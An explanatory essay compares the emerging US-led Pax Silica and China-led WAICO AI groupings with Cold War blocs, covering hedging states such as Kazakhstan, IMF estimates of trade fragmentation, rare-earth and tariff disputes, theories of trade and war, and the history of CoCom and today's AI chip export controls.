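The US-led bloc so far has nothing like the Marshall Plan. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, a tiny amount in this industry. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of that money Congress had provided or the department had spent. The same was true of a planned system for checking sensitive cargo in Panama, worth up to $50 million. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* also finds few tangible results beyond a training programme with Stanford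 University and the pilot in Panama. It warns that the effort will suffer if partners do not see clear benefits.

### Selling the American stack

The larger inducement is commercial. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps the ones it selects with federal loans and guarantees. People in the industry call such a package a "stack", because each layer runs on the one below.

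Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, explained its aim at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said the United States has to build the best technology, secure its supply chains and "ensure American-led systems are the global default." The Carnegie Endowment (2026) accordingly sees Pax Silica as the front end of the effort to promote the American stack, and notes that the founding declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once.

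Leaving could be much harder for a customer of this programme than for a signatory of the declaration. Once a country has built its data centres around American chips, trained its engineers on them and moved government services to American cloud companies, switching means paying for much of it again. Chips also age within a few years, whereas a steelworks built in the 1950s kept working after its foreign builders went home. The customer therefore has to keep buying new chips, which the US government can refuse to license.

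### WAICO

On paper, WAICO is the more solid organisation because it rests on a treaty. Its 29 original signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and a dozen Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Very few of them are rich or close to the AI frontier.

According to Xinhua, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to consultation, shared benefit and a people-centred approach. These principles include no rules on whose chips members should buy or which other groups they should avoid. Xinhua also mentions no penalty for leaving. WAICO has had little time to develop working practices, and so far membership looks more like taking part in a conference than joining an alliance.

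Beijing presents WAICO's openness as its main attraction. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi calls it an answer to the call of the Global South (developing countries). WAICO is outside the UN system, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

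Xi also pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, open AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and promote a weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China was already providing more help than this through its ordinary lending. AidData, a research lab in Virginia that tracks Chinese finance, has counted official grants and loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

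Open-weight models are China's most popular AI export, but they give China little leverage, since a government that quarrels with Beijing might lose access only to later versions. Chinese-built networks and data centres, and the loans that finance them, create stronger ties.

### Are they blocs?

| | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding text | Treaty, 1949 | Treaty, 1955 | Political declaration, 2025 | Treaty, 2026 |
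| Main commitment | To help a member under attack | The same, under Soviet command | To cooperate on supply chains and protect technology | To cooperate on AI development and rules |
| What keeps members in | American guarantee and troops; early on, aid | Soviet troops, party control, trade | Hope of American chips and investment | Chinese training and finance, a say in the rules |
| Cost of leaving | Loss of protection | Possible invasion | None in the text; perhaps worse access to chips | None known |

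Neither grouping is a bloc yet, because a country could leave either one and keep its army, its borders and most of its trade.

But many Pax Silica members already belong to an American-led bloc bound by defence treaties. Britain, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands are in NATO, while Japan, South Korea and Australia have their own treaties with the United States. These countries have strong reasons not to anger Washington, regardless of the AI declaration. China's only formal defence treaty, by contrast, is with North Korea. Russia, its most powerful partner in WAICO, buys Chinese technology but does not take orders from Beijing.

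The AI groupings' short history is another reason for caution. Pax Silica is a year old and WAICO less than five months, whereas eight years passed between Truman's speech and the Warsaw Pact. In 1947 the Western bloc consisted of little more than an aid proposal and many meetings. Yet Europe's smaller countries lost the option of belonging to both systems that July, when Stalin decided that Czechoslovakia could not, long before either half of the continent had an alliance. If the AI groupings harden, smaller countries may likewise have to choose a side before any formal alliance exists.

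### Kazakhstan signs twice

As of October 2026, Kazakhstan was the only country in both Pax Silica and WAICO, by RUSI's count. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June, and Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. The next day, at the Shanghai AI conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev stood at Xi's right for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of Guterres.

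Kazakhstan has good reasons to want ties with both blocs. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will become another export industry. The country has cheap electricity and the minerals that AI hardware needs, but it cannot make the hardware. Both of its national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer working with Nvidia, has agreed to help build a data-centre site at the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, with a planned investment of $10 billion and, according to the minister, 100,000 chips. Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025. The country also has long borders with China and Russia.

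By September, Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay on both sides, according to RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*. The State Department's position is that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in initiatives" that promote a competing vision of AI, according to Chan and Tang's (2026) Associated Press report, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

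This is the closest parallel so far to Stalin's message to Prague, because a leading power has told a smaller country not to join the other side's project. But the threat is much weaker, since Kazakhstan risks losing chips and investment, whereas the Czechoslovak leaders knew that Stalin could destroy them. The word "substantively" also leaves room for a compromise in which Kazakhstan attends meetings in Shanghai but does nothing there that Washington objects to.

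The warning has not visibly stopped business. On 2 October, Kazakhstan's national telecoms company and Firebird's local affiliate signed an initial agreement to build a data centre. Carrying out the threat would also deprive American companies of a large customer and give Chinese suppliers an opening, much as Khrushchev's withdrawal of his specialists eventually helped Washington. Kazakhstan would still suffer a serious loss, because China would struggle to supply as many chips of the same quality. "We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang.

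### From nonalignment to hedging

Many countries also refused to choose a side in the first Cold War. In 1955, 29 Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia, and in 1961 the leaders of Yugoslavia, India, Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia led the founding of the Non-Aligned Movement. Its members were supposed to stay out of military alliances tied to the superpowers' rivalry, but they never promised to refuse money from either bloc. The Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain all built steelworks in India at about the same time. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union eventually financed it instead.

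The Non-Aligned Movement protected its members' freedom better in economic matters than in military ones. Egypt came to depend on Soviet weapons, India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971, and many of the period's worst wars took place in countries that belonged to neither alliance. Still, most nonaligned governments got through the Cold War without giving either superpower a permanent say over their foreign policy.

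Nonaligned states stayed out of both Cold War alliances. States that hedge today try to join any grouping they find useful, keeping ties to both powers so as not to depend on either. India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, has signed a declaration in San Francisco whose participants call themselves "aligned partners", as have Qatar and the UAE, which are also members of the movement. Yet India and the UAE still belong to BRICS, a club of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

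Indonesia and Brazil are founding members of the China-led WAICO, but Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, says her country should be able to belong to both groupings and choose the best system. Saudi Arabia mixes Chinese and US suppliers within a single company, its AI start-up Humain. Humain offers a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model, while the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for more computing power.

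Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that states are managing their dependencies across the whole AI stack, from minerals to legal norms, rather than choosing sides. This describes Saudi Arabia well. It even describes Japan, which sides firmly with the US on security and advanced chips but, according to a Japanese scholar interviewed by Chan and Tang, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for less risky uses. A country can run a Chinese model on an American chip, whereas in the 1950s it could not have put half its air force under Soviet command and half under American command.

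Some argue that countries are losing room to choose between the blocs because AI has so few suppliers. In the first Cold War, a nonaligned country could buy a steelworks from any of several industrial countries, but frontier AI comes almost entirely from two. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment write that even Britain's and Germany's access to advanced systems "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, published in *Time*, Vashistha (2026) complains more broadly that the rest of the world has little say in how the technology is built and governed. If Washington banned running Chinese models in data centres that rely on American chips, mixing suppliers would immediately become much harder.

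The opposite argument is that competition gives the countries in between something to bargain with. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, calls them "swing countries". He thinks Beijing has to court them because it is trying to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has allies. Some swing countries have minerals, energy or capital that both sides want, and Chinese open-weight models give them a fallback if American terms become too harsh. France hopes to provide another fallback with Mistral, its leading AI company.

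Both arguments are partly right, but about different countries. The Gulf states can offer money and energy, Indonesia has nickel and copper, and India has an enormous market, so Washington would lose something by shutting any of them out. A small country without such assets can still download a Chinese model, but it has little to offer in exchange for chips. Even the stronger countries depend on Washington tolerating their ties to China, because they need new chips every few years and China cannot yet supply substitutes. Singapore may soon test that tolerance. It is a founder of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but it says it is considering joining WAICO as well. Washington would find it much harder to call Singapore an untrustworthy partner than to say the same of Kazakhstan.

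## Trade between the blocs

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other, while the United States and China still exchange hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. People who doubt that the first Cold War will repeat itself often cite this difference first, assuming that countries avoid fighting their suppliers and customers. Measured by trade, today's split is much smaller than the old one, but the old one also opened slowly, and European countries went to war in 1914 despite trading with each other.

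### How far the world has split

*Changing Global Linkages* (2024), by Gopinath, Gourinchas and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, directly compares trade between blocs today with trade between blocs during the first Cold War. It uses a gravity model, the standard tool for explaining who trades with whom. In this model, two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart.

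For the recent period, they sorted countries by their votes in the UN General Assembly. The quarter closest to the United States made up one bloc, the quarter closest to China made up the other, and the rest counted as nonaligned. They then fitted an equation to the trade between pairs of countries in each quarter from 2017 to early 2024. Slightly simplified, it reads:

expected trade = exp(β₁ × Rival × After + β₂ × Nonaligned × After + pair + exporter + importer)

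"Rival" is 1 if the two countries belong to opposite blocs and 0 otherwise. "Nonaligned" is 1 if at least one of them is nonaligned, and "After" is 1 from the start of 2022, around when Russia invaded Ukraine. The pair term controls for all lasting features of the two countries' relationship, such as distance or a shared language. The time-varying exporter and importer terms control for anything that affects a country's trade with all its partners, such as a recession. β₁ therefore measures how trade between rivals changed after the invasion, compared with trade within the blocs.

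The coefficient β₁ is an exponent, so converting it to a percentage requires raising e (about 2.718) to that power. For the recent period, β₁ is −0.1212, which gives 0.886, so trade between rivals was 11.4 percent lower than if it had kept pace with trade inside the blocs. Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage is roughly accurate only when it is small. The Cold War coefficient of −1.1076 means a fall of 67 percent, not 111 percent.

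| Pairs of countries | Period | Coefficient | Change relative to trade within blocs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In rival blocs | 1947–1990 | −1.108 | −67% | −73% to −59% |
| In rival blocs | From early 2022 | −0.121 | −11% | −21% to −1% |
| At least one nonaligned | 1947–1990 | −0.464 | −37% | −60% to 0% |
| At least one nonaligned | From early 2022 | 0.004 | No measurable change | −9% to +11% |

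Given the ranges implied by the study's standard errors, chance cannot explain the difference between 67 and 11 percent. The 11 percent estimate is less certain, because when Gopinath and colleagues cut the Chinese bloc to seven countries, including Russia, Belarus and Syria, it stayed about the same but was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the recent fall also comes from Russia, whose trade with the euro area collapsed while China's share of Russia's trade more than doubled. The trade result broadly holds when either the United States or China is left out, so the dispute between those two cannot be the whole explanation.

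The 67 percent reflects how far trade between the blocs fell behind trade within them, which boomed. It does not mean that East–West trade shrank by two-thirds. Trade between the blocs fell from around 10–15 percent of world trade to less than 5 percent, according to *Cold War II?*, Gopinath's 2023 speech on the same research. The bloc lists are fixed, so China counts as part of the Eastern bloc even in the 1980s, long after its break with Moscow, which probably makes the separation look smaller than it was. But Campos, Heid and Timini, whom Gopinath and colleagues cite, used a different model and estimated that the Cold War cut East–West trade roughly in half, the same effect as a 48 percent tariff.

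### A slow start

Trade between the Cold War blocs took at least five years to fall clearly behind trade within them, and more than a decade to reach its lowest point. The United States built up its restrictions in stages. It raised tariffs on communist countries back to roughly their 1930 level, restricted exports of strategic goods through CoCom and other controls, and imposed total embargoes on China and North Korea.

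Gopinath and colleagues warn against complacency for this reason. In the first two years after the invasion of Ukraine, the fall in trade between rivals was not significantly different from the fall in the first years after 1947. Their data end in early 2024, before Trump's second-term tariffs. If a separation that began in 2022 followed the Cold War timetable, it would not become unmistakable until around 2027.

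Cutting trade between the blocs would cost much more now than it did in the early Cold War. Goods trade rose from 12 percent of world output in 1947–1952 to an average of about 44 percent in 2019–2023. Raw materials and other primary goods fell from over 40 percent of that trade to 14 percent, while the share of parts and finished products grew. A country that loses its usual supplier of wheat can generally buy wheat elsewhere, but a factory may need a year or more to replace a component designed for its product.

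### Connector countries

A connector country is a nonaligned economy, such as Vietnam, through which trade and investment pass between rival blocs. China's share of American goods imports fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 14 percent in 2023, after Trump imposed his first tariffs on Chinese goods. Some electronics production moved to Vietnam, but Gopinath noted that factories there still buy most of their inputs from China. Chinese companies have also built factories in Mexico, which has a free-trade agreement with the United States.

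Gopinath and colleagues compared 57 nonaligned countries in the years before and after 2018. Countries whose share of US imports grew by 1 percent tended to take a 1.6 percent larger share of China's exports. The link was especially strong in products covered by the 2018 tariffs and absent before the trade war, so low-wage countries getting better at exporting would not explain it. The team ran a similar test on 81 nonaligned countries for the early 1950s and found no connection between buying from the East and selling to the West.

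The nonaligned countries of the 1950s were poorly placed to act as go-betweens. In 1950 the two blocs together produced about 85 percent of world output, shipping was expensive, and even in 1960 the typical nonaligned country charged an average tariff of 40 percent. By 2019 that tariff had fallen to 12 percent. Many of the countries that now hedge between Washington and Beijing can also profit from the trade between them.

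Direct trade has fallen further since the study. American imports of Chinese goods dropped from about $440 billion in 2024 to a little over $300 billion in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the US trade deficit with China was $32.3 billion, smaller than its deficits with Vietnam ($61.2 billion), Taiwan ($53.1 billion) and Mexico ($52.7 billion) (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services*, 2026). In July, US imports from Vietnam, Taiwan, Mexico, Thailand and South Korea all reached record levels (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026).

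Not all of this is rerouted Chinese trade. Morningstar's *U.S. Trade Deficit Contracted in September* (2026) reports that the building of AI data centres has caused a surge in imports. In July, American imports of computers rose by $6.9 billion from the month before, and imports of computer accessories rose by $6.6 billion. Taiwanese companies make many of the servers for these data centres, in Taiwan and in Mexico. AI is dividing the two powers politically, but it is also tying the United States more closely to Asian suppliers, some of which depend on Chinese parts.

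China has meanwhile found many other customers. Its trade surplus reached a record of nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025, and its exports in October 2026 were 35.2 percent higher than a year earlier, according to ABC News' *China’s trade surplus edges closer to last year’s record* (2026).

Connector trade makes it hard to tell how much the two powers still depend on each other. An American company that switches from buying laptops in China to buying them in Vietnam still depends on China if the Vietnamese factory needs Chinese components. Gopinath and colleagues point out that such detours can lengthen supply chains without making them safer. Governments that want real separation would have to restrict trade through the connectors too, and those countries would then lose much of the benefit of staying nonaligned.

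### Tariffs, truces and rare earths

Trump raised tariffs on China again after returning to office in 2025. By mid-April his new tariffs on most Chinese goods totaled 145 percent, and China had responded with tariffs of 125 percent. Few goods can be sold at a profit under such rates. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut the US rate to 30 percent and the Chinese rate to 10 percent while they negotiated.

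China's most effective response was to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for products such as electric motors, hard drives and missiles. The ores are fairly common, but China does around 90 percent of the world's refining. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of the metals, and within weeks carmakers in several countries had to stop some production for lack of magnets.

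In October, Beijing went much further, adding more metals and claiming the right to license foreign-made products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses, would need case-by-case approval. It also restricted lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff, then met Xi in South Korea at the end of the month. China paused the October measures for a year, and the United States reduced some tariffs and suspended a new rule that had widened its own export controls. The suspension was a notable success for China, because Washington had long refused to discuss technology controls in trade talks.

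China's pause on its new rare earth controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that a return of the controls could halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. The day before the deadline, China extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate suspension, of mineral controls aimed at the United States, now runs until 27 January. The two governments are still negotiating a longer deal.

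The United States also treats its allies differently in trade than it did during the first Cold War. After 1945 it opened its market to them, partly to make them strong enough to resist communism, and trade inside the Western bloc flourished. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, and his administration has had to look for other legal grounds. In November it proposed maximum tariffs of 20 to 40 percent on 14 trading partners, accusing them of promoting excess industrial capacity. The list includes China, Japan and the European Union, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. trade deficit widens in October as imports surge to record high* (2026). Japan and the European Union have both signed the Pax Silica declaration, and a government that wants to build a bloc has little reason to tax its members this heavily.

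### Does trade make war too expensive?

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and contracts, which an invading army would destroy. In later versions of the argument, war disrupts trade, so leaders with more trade to lose should be more careful. The statistical evidence is divided. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries whose economies relied heavily on trade with each other had fewer military disputes. Katherine Barbieri, who measured dependence differently and studied 1870 to 1938, found that close trading partners had more military disputes.

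The usual objection to the claim that trade prevents war is that Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being among each other's best customers. Lloyd's of London even insured much of the German merchant fleet. Norman Angell had argued before the war that such a conflict would be ruinous even for the winner, though not impossible. He was right, but the prospect of ruin did not prevent the war.

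Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defended the argument that trade discourages war in 2012. They pointed out that the First World War began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and drew in Russia, all of them less integrated into the world economy than Britain, France or Germany. The better-connected powers had settled their earlier crises. During a confrontation over Morocco in 1911, for instance, investors pulled money out of Berlin and the stock market fell sharply, which may have made the German government more willing to compromise. On this view, trade restrained the better-connected powers, but alliances pulled them into a war that began between other countries. Alliances could have the same effect today, since the United States has allies all along China's coast.

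The Geneva truce of 2025 fits Angell's argument well, because both governments backed down once they saw what a near-halt in trade would cost. But that dispute was about trade itself. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though it supplied a large part of Europe's gas. Estimates of the potential losses also suggest that trade alone is a limited restraint. Gopinath cites a simulation in which ending all trade between two blocs lowers world output by about 2.5 percent, or by up to 7 percent if economies adjust badly. This would be a severe recession, but it is unlikely to deter leaders who are willing to risk a nuclear war over Taiwan. The superpowers of the first Cold War avoided a direct war for four decades although they had almost no trade with each other.

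### What leaders expect

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care less about how much they trade today than about whether they expect the trade to last. Dependence encourages peace when they expect trade to continue, but it makes them more dangerous when they expect a rival to cut them off, because they may prefer to fight while they still can.

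Leaders' expectations about future trade can change whether a war looks worthwhile, even if the amount of trade today is the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that continued trade is worth 10 to a country and losing it is worth −10, because whole industries depend on it. If the country's leaders see a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, they value peace at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If they see only a 20 percent chance, they value it at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. A war that they value at −3 therefore looks worse than peace in the first case and better in the second.

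Japan in 1941 is the best example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, before its reserves ran down. Copeland also applies the theory to the first Cold War. In 1972 Washington promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, but Congress made them depend on freer emigration, and Moscow cancelled the agreement in January 1975 as détente began to weaken. The theory works less well for 1914. Copeland argues that German leaders feared that Britain, France and Russia would shut them out of markets and raw materials. But German trade was at record levels, and in July 1914 the generals in Berlin talked mostly about the growth of Russia's army and railways. They expected their position to get worse, but mainly in military terms.

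Copeland's theory has mixed implications for now. China's exports to the world are growing fast, so its government has little reason to be pessimistic about trade in general, but its prospects of buying advanced American technology are far worse. American farmers also have reason to be pessimistic. *U.S. Farm Trade Deficit Narrows 46% as Exports Rise* (Good, 2026) reports that soybean shipments to China fell by 33 percent in the fiscal year to September 2026. Companies also can't plan as far ahead under the truce as they could before, because the 2025 version lasted a year and the current extension lasts two months.

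### Dependence as a weapon

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman take a less hopeful view of trade ties in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing that they make coercion possible and that countries at the edges of a network are the most exposed. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs because people want to use the bank, cable or supplier that everyone else uses. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut an enemy off. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, to cut off Iranian banks.

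The blocs in the first Cold War had few opportunities to use trade as leverage because they had few economic links. When President Jimmy Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan, Argentina and other suppliers sold the Soviets much of the grain they needed. An embargo fails if the target can buy elsewhere, and no single country controlled the grain trade.

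Britain in 1914 was closer to what Farrell and Newman describe. It dominated shipping, insurance, finance and undersea telegraph cables, and it cut Germany's Atlantic cables on the first full day of the war. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Royal Navy had planned to bring down the German economy by denying it these services. He argues that the government retreated within months because this was damaging British business and relations with the United States. Other historians think he exaggerates the plan. Either way, the prospect of British economic warfare did not keep Germany from going to war.

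Farrell and Newman's argument explains the events of 2025 better than the other two. Beijing used its hold on refining much as Washington had used its hold on chips, and its October rule on foreign-made products closely resembled American export rules. The original argument put less stress on the possibility that two rivals might each control something the other needs. Each can then punish the other for an attack on its economy, and so far this has produced truces.

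As Khrushchev found with China, though, a cut-off uses up leverage and gives the victim a reason to pay for substitutes. The United States and its Pax Silica partners are investing in minerals from outside China, and China is spending heavily on its own chips. Refineries and chip factories take years to build, so both countries will probably remain vulnerable for some time, but perhaps not for equally long. If one were about to escape its dependence, the other would have a reason to carry out its own threat before it lost its force.

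## Denying technology to the other side

Governments that deny technology to a rival give up sales, and the leverage that comes with them, to keep the rival weaker for as long as possible. Western governments denied technology to communist countries from 1949 to 1994, and the United States has done the same to China's AI industry since October 2022. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, though historians doubt that the embargo was the main reason. Chinese AI developers are also short of computing power, yet their models are only months behind American ones.

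### How CoCom worked

The United States began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc in 1948, but a ban on American machine tools would have little effect if Moscow could order similar ones from Britain. To coordinate their restrictions, the United States and its main European allies agreed in November 1949 to set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. CoCom had no treaty, and for years its members avoided mentioning it in public. A small staff worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris. By the mid-1950s the members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

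CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. Every member had to agree to any change in the lists, and each government enforced them under its own laws. A company that wanted to sell a listed machine to Poland, for example, applied to its own government. Officials could approve minor items themselves, but for anything more sensitive they had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any member could block. During détente the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member, many of them for computers. After the invasion of Afghanistan, it refused to approve any more exceptions for the Soviet Union.

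Because decisions had to be unanimous, Washington could block its allies' sales, but it could not lengthen the lists without their consent. American officials often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while the Europeans, who had more trade to lose, wanted to restrict only goods of clear military value. A 1951 American law threatened to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the communist bloc, but presidents repeatedly found reasons not to apply it. In 1954, with Winston Churchill pressing for more trade, the members cut the lists heavily. Three years later Britain abandoned the stricter rules for China that Washington had insisted on since the Korean War, and most of the others followed.

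The worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 Reagan tried to stop it as punishment for martial law in Poland, with an order that covered European companies using American technology. The British and French governments told their companies to honour their contracts anyway, and Reagan gave up after five months.

CoCom also relied on each member country to catch violations by its own companies. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the controllers. The export papers falsely described the machines as simpler models that needed no CoCom approval. An employee of the trading company that arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba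 Machine's denial. The sale became public only in 1987, and members of Congress protested by smashing a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol.

Better propellers make submarines quieter, and the Pentagon blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines harder to hear. But the submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, partly because the Walker spy ring in the US Navy had told Moscow how well the Americans could track the older boats.

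### What the embargo achieved

Soviet engineers designed good computers of their own in the 1950s, but they had fallen behind by the late 1960s. The government then decided to copy the System/360, a family of computers that IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972, when IBM was already selling the next generation. By the mid-1980s, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union was roughly ten years behind in large computers and a little less in microprocessors. At the end of that decade, the United States had tens of millions of personal computers and the Soviet Union had a few hundred thousand.

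The planned economy probably did more than CoCom to hold back Soviet chipmaking. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they had little reason to stop a production line and switch to a better product, and there was no consumer market to pay for making chips by the million. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller also blames the Soviet decision to copy Western chips, because by the time a Soviet factory could make a given chip, Western factories had moved on to much better ones.

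The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded in *Western Economic Warfare* (1968) that the early embargo had hardly weakened the Soviet military, because Moscow gave its arms factories priority for scarce goods. Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), judges narrow controls on military technology, which the allies were willing to enforce, more favorably than attempts to damage the whole Soviet economy. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls had cost the American economy about $9 billion in one year.

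There is some evidence for CoCom's value in the trouble that Soviet agencies took to get around it.

### What spies could steal

The most valuable leak came before CoCom existed. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately gave Moscow information on the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Espionage could not save much more time because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors.

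By the 1970s, technology theft was part of Soviet industrial planning. Ministries submitted requests, a central commission ranked them, and the KGB and other agencies tried to fill them. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave the French about 4,000 documents, which President François Mitterrand shared with Reagan. A public 1985 American report described thousands of Soviet military projects that benefited each year from Western technology. Most of the documents Soviet collectors obtained were unclassified.

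Working from Vetrov's list of requests, the CIA supplied Soviet buyers with doctored designs and faulty chips, according to Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the scheme. A later claim that sabotaged software blew up a Siberian gas pipeline remains unconfirmed.

Despite all this theft, Soviet computing remained about a decade behind. A spy could bring home a machine or the drawings of a chip, but a factory needs many machines, very pure chemicals, spare parts and people who know how to make them work together. The bomb was an easier case, because even a few bombs were worth having and Stalin would commit whatever resources they required. AI developers need hundreds of thousands of chips, so in this respect they are more like the Soviet computer industry than the bomb project.

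### The chain behind an AI chip

No country makes the best AI chips alone, so the controls apply at several points in the supply chain. They are strongest where one or two companies dominate.

| Link | Who controls it | What US rules restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD and Google in the US; Huawei in China | Sales of powerful chips to China |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands; American and Japanese firms | Sales to China of machines for advanced chips |
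| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan; SMIC in China | Making advanced chips for Chinese customers |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea; Micron in the US; CXMT in China | Sales to China of high-bandwidth memory |
| Data centres | Mostly American companies; Chinese ones inside China | Advanced chips for Chinese companies anywhere in the world |
| Cloud access | American and Asian operators | Advanced chips for data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of compute |
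| Models | American and Chinese developers | No specific control on weights since November 2026 |

The October 2022 rules blocked sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. They also stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. The chip limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced that speed and kept selling to China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap and extended the rules on chipmaking machines to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024 the department added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor to feed it data quickly.

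Lithography, the use of light to print circuits on silicon, is the part of chipmaking that China finds hardest to replace. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC so has to expose the finest layers several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. According to Epoch AI, a research group, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for the extreme ultraviolet machines until after 2030.

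The United States has no equivalent of CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated Western export controls, to restrict technology sales to China. Russia belongs to CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, and can block new controls because members decide by consensus. American officials instead persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking machines in 2023. They also claim authority over foreign goods that depend on American technology, much as Reagan did in 1982 when he tried to block equipment for the Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. That claim is easier to enforce now because TSMC and ASML would struggle to replace American tools and parts.

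Allied companies can still be fooled, as CoCom's members were. In 2024 investigators learned that TSMC had been making AI chips for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the total at about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. They gave China about as much computing power as a million H100s, the Nvidia chip analysts use as a unit of measurement. By comparison, smugglers had typically moved tens of thousands of chips.

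American policy has also changed direction more than once. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide licensing rules that included controls on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce them. In January 2026 it also replaced the almost automatic refusal of sales to Chinese buyers with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China still could not buy.

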